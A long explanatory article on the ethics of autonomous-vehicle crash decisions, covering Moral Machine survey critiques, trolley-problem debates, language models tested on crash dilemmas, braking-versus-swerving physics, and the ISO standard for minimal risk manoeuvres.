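Moral Machine users who thought a car should ignore people's sex had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this design produced much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. For their main study, they recruited samples that roughly matched the US and UK populations and kept the 2,352 people who passed the attention checks. Half the questionnaire's versions offered two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The other half added the option of treating both groups' lives equally.

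When people had only two options, their choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. When they could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. In another study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars they would rather allow on the road, and 89.9% chose the one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered age, sex and status.

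In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't, which made the third sound better. They pointed out that one could just as accurately describe the third as a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried to fix this in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Equal treatment still won on most questions, but for half of them its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. On lawfulness, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

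The team also released its own unpublished data. After their 13 choices, some users saw a slider for each attribute and could set it in the middle to show that the attribute shouldn't matter. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most still wanted to favour humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians and swerving, the most common setting was the middle. Social status was the one clear reversal, since users had favoured high-status characters in their choices but set the slider to equal treatment. The sliders avoid the loaded wording, but each started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have anchored people to the answers Bigman and Gray were questioning.

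Equal treatment also leaves open what the car should do, because a car that ignores sex still has to hit either the man or the woman. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, prefer the term "impartiality", meaning that certain facts have no influence on a decision. They tested three impartial rules: staying on course, choosing at random, and alternating between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Their 102 participants each saw nine dilemmas, in which they could save one person, save the other or apply one of these rules. Participants chose staying on course 76% of the time when it was offered, random choice 67% and alternation 61%.

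Across these studies, support for ignoring sex barely depends on the wording, but support for ignoring age depends on it a great deal:

| Study | Impartial option | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | Treat both groups' lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, study 2 | Ignore personal features when deciding whom to kill | 92.6% | 61.1% |
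| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, and the last is small, so the wording may not explain the whole fall. Still, programming a car to favour women would be hard to defend on this evidence, and the evidence on children is unsettled.

Even a popular impartial rule, such as doing nothing, can give a terrible result. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, but only one of them if it swerves left or right. They suggest combining rules, so that the car first saves as many people as it can and then picks at random between the remaining options.

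### Braking when the outcome is uncertain

In these dilemmas the car can't brake. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a real emergency by letting the car brake and making the outcomes uncertain. A pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a car, which can make an emergency stop either in its lane or while swerving. Staying in the lane risks hitting the pedestrian, and swerving risks hitting a bystander on the pavement. In the first of two experiments, with 872 people on Mechanical Turk, the risk to the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the risk to the bystander was 50% or unknown.

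*To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that more than 85% of participants preferred the car to stay in its lane, and that about 70% did so when the bystander's risk was unknown. When both risks were 50%, people still found staying more acceptable than swerving. The risks did affect their choices, and nobody wanted to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%. Meder and colleagues conclude that people consider braking in the lane a reasonable default even when it doesn't minimise expected harm.

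The second experiment, with 766 people, tested whether hindsight changed participants' views about what the car should have done. If the car had stayed in its lane, their views didn't depend on whether it had hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when they learned that nobody had been hit, but fewer than 20% did when somebody had.

This is the best survey evidence in favour of the taxi that brakes in its lane, because the question resembles one that a car might face. But if the public forgives a car that brakes and hits someone, and blames one that swerves and hits someone, manufacturers have a reason to choose braking even where swerving is safer. If braking carries an 80% risk of hitting the pedestrian and swerving a 50% risk of hitting the bystander, always braking would cause 30 more collisions per hundred such incidents than always swerving. A regulator could reasonably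 accept some extra collisions in return for a car that other road users can predict, but would need to know how many.

### From a preference to a design

Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should be racist. A majority preference can be prejudiced or badly informed, so someone has to judge it before it goes into a car. The social-status result is a real example, because a designer who copied users' choices would have built in a bias that many of the same users rejected when they saw the sliders.

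Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, examined in seven studies how people's answers vary with the perspective they take and the way they decide. They argue that anyone who bases a machine's morality on human decisions has to account for such biases. That requires a standard for telling a bias from a moral view, which another survey can't provide.

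Awad and colleagues write that public preferences shouldn't necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that officials may have good reason to overrule them. But they argue that officials should know what the public prefers before they overrule it. For example, a 2017 German ethics commission ruled out distinctions based on age. A government that adopts this rule should be ready to explain it when a driverless car kills a child to spare an older person. If people find a rule intolerable, they may also refuse to use the cars.

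This is a sensible use of a survey, which can help to measure what people will tolerate. But parts of the paper are more ambitious. Awad and colleagues describe the three strongest preferences as possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, and hope that communities will decide what is right and have machines "unerringly follow" it. Critics who read the study as a step towards programming cars by popular vote had some basis for that reading, even if they gave too little weight to the caveats.

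A more technical objection is that the task supplies facts that no car has. Users knew each character's age and status, and knew for certain who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that these assumptions are "technologically unrealistic" but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. A car can detect whether a person is inside it and can usually count the people in front of it. It might distinguish a small child from an adult by size, but it cannot distinguish an executive from someone who is out of work. Bigman and Gray note that a car can treat people equally simply by not detecting such features.

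Preferences about deaths that are certain are a poor guide to preferences about risk, which is what a trajectory planner deals with. Someone who would kill one person to save two might not want the taxi to mount the pavement when the software estimates a 4% risk there and a 6% risk behind, since the estimates could be wrong and pedestrians don't expect a car on the pavement. Participants in Meder and colleagues' study gave different answers when they didn't know the bystander's risk.

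The task also leaves out the most obvious responses, such as stopping or asking a person what to do. Adding options can change people's answers a good deal. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, none of them from the Moral Machine. One option was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone the original had left out. People chose one of the new options about 60% of the time. But in dilemmas about human relationships and conflicts drawn from film plots, they rarely did so when the subject was safety and security. Choi and colleagues suggest that people want a decisive answer when somebody's safety is at stake. So the general result may not apply to crashes.

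The Moral Machine team could reply that they ruled out braking on purpose. If the car could stop, everyone would choose that, and the researchers would learn nothing about whose safety people put first. That is a good defence of the experiment, but it means designers can apply the answers only to a car that can no longer stop and knows exactly whom it will kill. Awad and colleagues concede that nobody knows how often similar situations occur, but hold that people need to agree on a response in advance, however rare they are. Whether such cases are worth planning for is part of a wider dispute about trolley problems.

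### Language models and the same dilemmas

Since 2023, researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on Moral Machine dilemmas, partly because some engineers are exploring the use of these models in driving software. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested four models and found that their choices broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans and larger groups, but tended to be more uncompromising.

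A larger test followed. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave 52 models up to 50,000 written dilemmas each and calculated the same nine effects as for the human users. They then combined the differences into a single distance:

distance = √(sum over the nine attributes of (model's effect − human effect)²)

A distance of 0 would mean the model's nine effects matched the human ones exactly. The closest model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from January 2024, scored 0.6, and the furthest scored about 2. GPT-4 models chose humans over pets, and larger groups over smaller ones, almost every time, with effects above 0.9 compared with about 0.6 for human respondents. Some models changed sharply between versions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers (0.7) to favouring pedestrians just as strongly. If a car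 took its priorities from such a model, a routine software update could make it favour pedestrians instead of passengers.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 model configurations and found that larger models were closer to the human average. The distance from that average was roughly proportional to *S*^−0.10, where *S* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model ten times larger would be about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation in distance. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

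Takemoto describes a smaller distance as better alignment with human moral preferences, but specifies that this means alignment with the average Moral Machine user, not with a universal standard. The measure still has the problem that Bigman and Gray identified. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's data, the human effects are about 0.1 for sex, 0.2 for fitness, 0.3 for status and 0.5 for age. A model that ignored these four attributes and matched people exactly on the other five would have a distance of √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25), or about 0.6. A model that treated people as most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted would therefore score no better than GPT-4, which had quite different faults.

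The models' answers also depend on conditions that should be irrelevant to a crash. Research cited by bin Ahmad and Takemoto shows that models' moral biases vary with the language of the question. According to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), Jin and colleagues translated 1,000 trolley-style stories into more than 100 languages and compared the models' answers with human norms across cultures. In the initial tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused to answer. Refusing might be sensible when a model is asked whether to kill a doctor or a homeless person, but it isn't an option for software driving a moving car.

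Engineers can use these studies to check a model for biases before adopting it, and to see how closely it reproduces the average answers of a particular group of website users. The studies are weak evidence of how a vehicle would behave, because the models read a description in which someone had already identified every person and settled every outcome, and they didn't have to steer or brake. A car may also have to decide within milliseconds. According to bin Ahmad and Takemoto, the large models that came closest to human answers were too slow for that, and the small ones that might be fast enough generally matched human answers less closely.

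## Are crash dilemmas the right model?

The Moral Machine and the harm-comparing designs both assume a car that must choose whom to hit. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) lists four features that make such a situation a trolley case: the car has two options, the outcome of each is known in advance, at least two parties stand to gain or lose, and no option satisfies every party. Critics have disputed nearly all of these features.

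Nyholm and Smids (2016) made one of the most discussed criticisms of the crash-dilemma model in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. They accept that some collisions are unavoidable and that engineers have to program cars for them, but they argue that the trolley problem is a poor guide to doing so.

### Certain deaths and uncertain risks

A car's software can never predict with certainty what each option will cause. Davnall (2019) points out in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* that most car accidents kill nobody, and that a small change in speed or angle can make a large difference to a pedestrian's injuries. Nyholm and Smids think reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes.

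Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under risk:

score of an action = sum over possible outcomes of (probability × moral value)

Someone deciding what to do needs to know the moral value of each possible outcome, and also the probabilities if the outcome is uncertain. Keeling thinks trolley cases help to settle the moral value, for example by testing whether killing a person is worse than letting one die.

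Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, thinks this misses the point. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, although other considerations can override it. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a single pedestrian a 10% risk of death and another gives ten pedestrians a 1% risk each. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 either way. Someone who thinks in terms of rights might object more to the first, because one person bears all the risk, or to the second, because it infringes ten people's rights. They can't work out which is worse from cases where the deaths are certain.

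Keeling could count exposure to risk as part of an outcome, since he defines outcomes very broadly. He would then need cases that involve risk to work out how much weight to give it. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, say such cases are easy to write, and give the example of a switch with an 80% chance of diverting the trolley. That's a good defence of thought experiments, but their example doesn't fit Keeling's definition of a trolley case, which requires the outcomes to be known.

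Davnall borrows an example from Barbara Fried to show what goes wrong when people separate outcomes from risks. A city is deciding whether to build a stadium, and there is a small chance that the work will kill somebody. The city must also decide how much to spend on keeping the builders safe, so it is choosing the probability of a death as well as whether to build. Leaving out that probability turns the decision into a question of how many deaths a given amount of sport is worth. A car's designer also chooses probabilities when setting the car's speed.

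Another problem with surveys is that an analyst can turn preferences about deaths that are certain into preferences about risks only by assuming that anyone who prefers A to B will also prefer a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in its place. Economists call this assumption the independence axiom, and Lundgren notes that people in experiments sometimes violate it.

### One choice or thousands

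A bystander at a switch makes one decision. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that a car's software doesn't work like that, and expects many cars to use a model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The software can't observe the true state of the road, so it keeps a "belief", a set of probabilities over the states the road might be in. It acts, takes in new sensor data, updates the belief and acts again. Its aim is to maximise a whole series of rewards:

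*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the current step, *r*₁ is the reward for the next, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each belief. A good policy might slow the car beside a parked van, losing a second now so that the car can still stop if a child runs out.

Roff adds that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of practice dilemmas, and that someone would have to specify the right answer to each. Philosophers disagree about those answers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a drone crash more than 11,500 times so that it could learn to navigate, but it would be unacceptable to let a car hit pedestrians so that it could learn to avoid them. Simulated crashes would remove the danger, but someone would still have to specify the right answers.

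Roff is right about the sequence, but it can still contain a dilemma. A policy assigns an action to every belief, including the belief that the car is about to hit one of two people. A car that never faced a dilemma in training will therefore still act when it faces one on the road, even though nobody has chosen what it should do. Patrick Lin, whose defence of trolley cases Roff reports, says they test whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. He also thinks programmers bear more responsibility than a surprised driver because they have time to get the answer right.

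Basl and Behrends use the same facts about training to draw a different conclusion. They imagine two programmers arguing over how much of the training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. One wants plenty, because those moments matter so much. The other fears that this would make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even lead it into more crashes. If a fleet killed 10,000 people a year in ordinary crashes, making ordinary driving 1% more deadly would kill another 100, which would outweigh 50 lives saved by dilemma training.

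So a designer might conclude from a trolley case that cars should save as many lives as possible, and still leave dilemmas out of the training. The resulting car might occasionally steer towards five people rather than one. Basl and Behrends don't claim that dilemma training has this side effect in practice, and it may not. They argue that designers choose a whole pattern of driving, so they can't copy the verdict on a trolley case into the car as an instruction.

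Frances Kamm, one of the main contributors to the trolley literature, imagined a choice of this sort in 1996. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes her example of a self-driving ambulance. Its programmers must set it either always to put speed first when carrying dying patients, even if it hits pedestrians, or never to do so. They know that the first setting will probably kill someone, but they don't know who. A car designer's position is more like theirs than like that of someone standing at a switch, though Kamm sees important differences between the ambulance and real self-driving cars.

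Kamm and Thomson both take the trolley problem to be the task of explaining why verdicts differ between cases, so a single case is only evidence for or against a principle. Nyholm now thinks comparing trolley cases with cars is almost certain to be useful, because even listing the differences clarifies what matters. That standard is easy to meet, and the 2016 critique would meet it too.

### Responsibility

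Trolley cases usually leave out who caused the danger and who will be held responsible for the result. Both matter a great deal on a road, where someone may have run a red light and a manufacturer may owe its passengers a protection that it doesn't owe to strangers. The time available to decide also matters. Courts make allowances for a driver who had half a second to react, but Nyholm and Smids argue that designers don't have this excuse, because they settled the car's response months earlier.

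Keeling replies that these omissions make trolley cases incomplete rather than irrelevant. If the difference between killing and letting die matters, it still matters when other factors do too. Basl and Behrends would add the missing facts to the cases, including who would be liable and for how much.

But adding them can reverse the verdict. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) assumes that the bystander should divert the trolley, yet still concludes that a car shouldn't swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path if that would put others at risk. Lawlor bases this conclusion on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed among the people involved. If Lawlor is right, a designer who used the trolley verdict as a first approximation would program the opposite of the right manoeuvre. For the taxi and the steel pipes, Lawlor's rule has the same effect as a veto on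 steering towards people.

Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes dilemmas as situations in which a car can't meet its obligations to its passengers and all other road users at once. This keeps the conflict between obligations but drops the idea that the car must decide whose life is worth more.

### How often dilemmas happen

In 2015 the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith complained that journalists, regulators and academics asked about "who to kill" more than anything else. In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, he hoped that incidents forcing a choice of victim would be "remarkably rare" once automated vehicles were good enough to replace human drivers. A year later Andrew Chatham, an engineer in Alphabet's X division, said that its cars had never had to choose between victims. They had driven millions of miles by then, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say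 If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016).

Nobody seems to have published an estimate from crash records of how often vehicles face a true dilemma. Such an estimate would be hard to make because crash reports seldom include what else a vehicle could have hit.

Chatham's evidence is weaker than it sounds. If something never happens in *N* miles, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3 in *N*. If the cars had driven two million miles, the rate could have been as high as 1.5 dilemmas per million miles. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives 39,254 US road deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. Chatham's record would therefore be compatible with about five million dilemmas a year on American roads.

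Much more driving has taken place since. According to *Waymo déclare que ses véhicules autonomes étaient impliqués dans des accidents*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, Waymo's driverless taxis have covered 440 million km. Even if they had met no dilemmas in that distance, the same calculation would allow for up to 36,000 dilemmas a year across the country. That would be almost one for every road death, so the real figure is surely much lower, but the cars haven't yet driven far enough to prove it from mileage alone.

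The usual reply to the objection that crash dilemmas are rare is that even rare events recur when there are enough cars. *All things equal* (2025), a study of what autonomous-vehicle experts think about trolley problems, bases this argument on the billions of miles people drive each year. One dilemma per 100 billion miles would mean 33 a year in the US, and one per billion miles would mean 3,300. Each driver could reasonably ignore a risk that small, but a company whose software drives every car would face such dilemmas repeatedly and respond the same way each time. *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, a post on the blog Freewheeling, calls it disingenuous to pretend that such cases will hardly ever happen, and suggests that companies fear the publicity an honest answer would bring.

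Better technology won't prevent every crash. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) considers a motorway where every car is automated and flawless. The cars could predict one another's movements, but animals would still run into the road, and Goodall cites 256,000 American crashes involving wildlife. Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) argues that some crashes would be unavoidable even for a car with complete knowledge and almost no reaction time. Neither point shows that dilemmas are common, because most collisions with deer don't involve a choice between victims.

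Keeling goes further, arguing that trolley cases would matter even if no car ever encountered one. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles take up no space. They do take up space, but the law still predicts the behaviour of real gases well in many conditions. Trolley cases might likewise isolate how one feature of an action affects whether it is right.

To show how, Keeling responds to the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas won't help cars do it. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A nearby car can brake and let the motorcycle kill several pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. If harm were the only thing that mattered, the car would have to accelerate, but few people would think it must.

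This reply is a bit unfair to De Freitas and colleagues, because a "main safety goal" needn't be the only thing that matters morally. The example is a much stronger objection to the weighted-sum designs. A planner that minimised total expected harm and could choose to accelerate would run the motorcyclist down, and its designers might not find out until it happened. Imaginary cases are an easy way to catch such faults.

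The comparison with physics is less convincing. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law and know when the law breaks down, such as at very high pressure. Nobody has a similar measure for moral verdicts. Keeling thinks critics must show that verdicts change radically in real conditions, while Lundgren thinks anyone who wants to influence policy must explain how verdicts about ideal cases apply to real roads. Lundgren's demand is the reasonable one for a designer who needs a number or a rule.

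### Braking or swerving

Davnall argues that the limits of tyre grip settle most supposed dilemmas. A tyre can supply only so much force before it slides, and braking and steering share that force. A car that swerves therefore has less grip left for slowing down and is more likely to skid or spin. Spinning is dangerous because the car may hit something side-on. In research Davnall quotes, a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact was 3% head-on and 25% on the driver's side. Davnall concludes that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response, at least when no other vehicle is involved.

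A rough calculation shows how much this depends on speed. Assume a dry road and a car that can either brake at 8 metres per second squared or move sideways at 5 metres per second squared without braking. It has to shift 2 metres to get round an obstacle. The calculation ignores reaction time, which would add the same distance to both manoeuvres. With the speed *v* in metres per second:

braking distance = *v*² ÷ (2 × 8)

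distance covered during the sidestep = *v* × √(2 × 2 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.89*v*

| Speed | Distance to brake to a stop | Distance to sidestep 2 m | Where only swerving avoids the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 7 m | Nowhere |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 12 m | Nowhere |
| 70 km/h | 24 m | 17 m | 17 to 24 m ahead |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 25 m | 25 to 48 m ahead |

Doubling a car's speed doubles the distance it needs to swerve around an obstacle but quadruples its braking distance. The two distances are equal at about 52 km/h. Below that speed, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop is also too close to swerve around it.

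For example, the taxi travelling at 50 km/h had about 11 metres left before the pipes once it had reacted. In that distance it could have moved only 1.5 metres sideways, which isn't enough to clear a blocked lane. Either swerve would probably have ended with the taxi hitting the pipes at an angle, so software with a decent model of the taxi's movement would rule out both before making any moral comparison.

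Davnall's conclusion is too strong at 100 km/h. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, a car that brakes in its lane hits it at 61 km/h, while one that swerves misses it. Davnall would still have the car brake, even beside an empty verge, because the grip is uncertain and the grass may hide something. That caution does little harm at low speed, but here it means accepting a near-certain impact that would probably kill a pedestrian.

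If there is a person in the space beside the obstacle, the car faces a real dilemma and Davnall's argument regains much of its force. Forces at right angles combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so a car using 5 of its 8 units of grip to turn has about 6.2 left for braking. After 30 metres it would still be doing 72 km/h, so it would hit the second person harder than it would have hit the first. Swerving would make sense only if the two paths differed greatly, for example if there were five people straight ahead and one to the side. Davnall doubts that sensors could reliably count people standing behind one another.

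These figures favour swerving because they leave out the room needed to straighten up. After shifting 2 metres, the car is still sliding sideways at 16 km/h and needs another 2 metres of sideways room to straighten. If it has only 2 metres in total, it must start straightening halfway, and the manoeuvre takes 35 metres at 100 km/h. On the other hand, the speed above which swerving beats braking falls to about 36 km/h if a 1-metre sidestep is enough, or if a wet road halves the grip for both braking and steering.

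Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) argues that the assumptions behind trolley cases conflict with one another. As Keeling summarises the point, a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while one fast enough to face a dilemma is unlikely to have the control to choose. The calculation supports the first claim but only partly supports the second, since a car at 100 km/h still has a stretch of road in which it can physically make one sharp manoeuvre.

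The stretch of road in which only a swerve could help a car avoid an obstacle is about 23 metres long at 100 km/h and 6 metres at 70 km/h. If obstacles appeared at random distances, slowing from 100 to 70 km/h would remove nearly three quarters of these cases. The speed a designer sets for approaching a blind bend therefore affects how often the car can face a dilemma.

### Is the dilemma a myth?

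Many engineers say that a car facing a dilemma has already made a mistake. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, makes a version of this argument in Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues' *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Learner drivers are taught to slow down when they turn into a narrow street where something might suddenly block the way. Kuipers calls such moments "upstream decision points", and thinks driving skill lies in recognising them rather than in choosing the lesser of two evils.

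David Twohig, who used to work at Waymo, goes further and calls the dilemma a myth, because in theory a self-driving car could never be unable to prevent the crash. The French motoring site Caradisiac, which reports his claim in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), adds a sceptical "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

For this to be true of obstacles in the road, the car would always have to be able to stop before the nearest place from which something could emerge. With the same braking figure and still no allowance for reaction time, its limit would be 32 km/h with a parked van 5 metres ahead, and 64 km/h with trees 20 metres ahead that might hide a deer, even on a road where everyone else is doing 100. Sütfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, doubt that people would put up with this.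 Owners might switch the system off, and drivers stuck behind the car might overtake dangerously. Slowing to 32 km/h for parked vans seems reasonable in a city, but slowing to 64 km/h for trees is harder to defend.

A car can't avoid every collision by driving at a safe speed. Nyholm and Smids imagine a lorry that leaves its lane and heads straight for a car with five passengers, whose only escape is a pavement where an elderly man is walking. The car has made no mistake, and Davnall concedes that braking to a halt would do little to soften the collision. Cars also make mistakes. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, found that a widely used computer vision system sometimes failed to detect people in yellow high-visibility clothing. A car with that fault might detect a road worker only when it was too late to stop. The car would still have to respond, even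 though someone had made an error earlier.

Twohig's claim is therefore false as stated, but a weaker version is true. Careful driving can prevent most dilemmas that begin with something standing in or stepping into the car's path, and it has little downside at city speeds.

### Safety before crash ethics

Lundgren wants policymakers to decide what "safe" means, how to measure safety and how much of it to demand before they consider how cars should crash. Two early deaths support this order, since better rules for choosing between victims would not have helped in either case. Nyholm describes a 2016 crash in which a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a white lorry, killing the man inside the car, because its sensors didn't distinguish the lorry from the bright sky. In 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona.

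A small cut in road deaths would also save more lives than a perfect rule for crash dilemmas, unless dilemmas are surprisingly common. Cutting US road deaths by 1% would save about 390 people a year. If dilemmas occurred once per 100 billion miles, a rule that saved an extra life every time would save 33 people a year. The rule would begin to rival general safety improvements at one dilemma per billion miles, but there would then be one dilemma for every 12 road deaths.

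Safety is hard to measure, partly because the result depends on which harms are counted. Lundgren gives the example of roundabouts, which tend to have more crashes than ordinary junctions but fewer serious ones. Someone counting all crashes would therefore prefer the junction, but someone following Vision Zero, a policy that aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries, would build the roundabout. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects to trolley thinking in the same spirit, asking why people debate which deaths are acceptable instead of working to end road deaths.

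How much safer Waymo's cars are than human drivers also depends on which crashes are counted. *3,1 fois moins d'accidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the American insurers' road-safety institute found 68% fewer crashes than among human drivers. Waymo's own figures, in the Developpez.com report, are 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Koopman has said that automated vehicles should be 10 to 100 times safer than people, partly to leave a margin for surprises. By these figures, Waymo meets that standard for crashes with serious injuries or worse (20 times safer) but not for crashes overall (about three times safer).

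Even a company that puts safety first makes an ethical tradeoff when it decides how soon to release its cars, before any of them faces an emergency. Smith asks how regulators should balance caution against urgency. Waiting for better cars leaves people to die in crashes with human drivers, while releasing cars early leads to the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived. William Widen, a law professor in the discussion with Koopman and Kuipers, worries that companies will accept losses now in the hope of gains later, using other road users as test subjects.

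For emergencies, Smith suggests weighting a few general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding people, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane, and accepts that a car following them will sometimes make the wrong choice. The weights would still need to be chosen carefully. If a car travelling at 100 km/h had an obstacle 30 metres ahead and an empty lane beside it, putting staying in its lane above avoiding obstacles would lead to a needless, serious crash.

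## How a vehicle brings itself to a safe stop

The taxi that meets the steel pipes has working sensors, software and brakes. Its designers also have to decide what it should do if one of these fails, or if it starts to snow and the taxi can't drive in snow. The usual answer is that it should stop. Engineers call the stopped state the minimal risk condition, and the driving that takes the vehicle there from normal operation the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM).

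ISO's international standard for these stops, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), distinguishes an MRM from collision avoidance, such as the taxi's emergency braking for the pipes. Collision avoidance deals with objects in the road and is part of normal driving. An MRM deals with abnormal conditions, such as a fault in the automated driving system, and collision avoidance keeps running alongside it. The aim is to stop in the safest achievable way, even if the car could stop more quickly. A car that loses a camera on a motorway, for example, shouldn't brake as hard as it can and surprise the lorry driver behind.

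### From the fault to the stop

The car first has to detect that something is wrong. The ISO standard gives three examples of events that can lead to an MRM: a component fails, the car is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), or a person in a Level 3 car doesn't take over when asked. The standard doesn't cover how the car should detect such events or decide to begin an MRM, because the industry hasn't agreed on how to classify them.

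For privately used cars, Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, offer a classification with 27 reasons for a stop.

| Group | Reasons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Driving failure within the ODD | 17 | Power failure, software error, lost radio connection, flash ice, violent interference by a passenger |
| Reaching or passing the limits of the ODD | 4 | Driver doesn't take over, unreliable sensor data, wrong road markings |
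| Unexpected, not considered in the design | 6 | Hazards that engineers overlooked, conditions that have changed since the last update |

Unexpected events are the hardest to detect. An engineer can write a check for low battery voltage, but not for a hazard nobody has thought of. The car will stop for such a hazard only if it causes a symptom the software already monitors, such as two sensors giving different positions for the kerb.

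Then the car has to decide whether it can carry on. Under the ISO standard, an MRM is a last resort for when the system can no longer perform the driving task. A car that waits for the weather to change while still inside its ODD isn't performing an MRM. Engineers need to choose the threshold carefully, because once an MRM has started the system can't return to normal by itself. A low threshold may leave the car blocking a road because of a smear on a camera, while a high one may let it drive on with a fault more serious than its software estimates. Kröger and Brettin describe research on a compromise, in which a damaged car keeps going under tighter limits. It might finish its trip at 30 km/h on quiet streets.

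If the car can't carry on, it chooses a type of stop. The published part of the standard covers the two simplest, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2), which both leave the car in a traffic lane. A road-shoulder stop (type 3) takes it out of traffic. ISO registered a project for a separate part of the standard on this type in August 2024.

As the names suggest, a car making a straight stop slows down without following the lane, while a car making an in-lane stop also steers to stay between the lines. The difference matters most at speed. Suppose a car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, about half of what it could manage on a dry road. From 100 km/h it needs 96 metres to stop. On a bend of radius *R*, a car that travels a distance *d* in a straight line drifts sideways by roughly:

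drift = *d*² ÷ (2*R*)

On a gentle motorway bend with a radius of one kilometre, the car would drift about 4.6 metres, more than the width of a lane. From 50 km/h it would drift only 30 centimetres.

The fault that forces a car to stop can also keep it from reaching the shoulder by disabling its steering, its power or its view of the lane beside it. Kröger and Brettin therefore recommend backup parts, preferably of a different design from the originals, so that one cause is less likely to disable both. They compare this to the nuclear industry's use of diesel generators of different designs for emergency power. If a fault disables the automated driving system completely, the vehicle may still have what the standard calls a failure mitigation strategy, a separate function that brings it to a controlled stop in its path.

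While the car is slowing down, it can switch to another type of stop, and a person in the car can take over. It may break traffic rules if that lowers the risk, for example by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. It has to report its status to people inside and outside the car. Once it has stopped, a function called standstill management holds it there.

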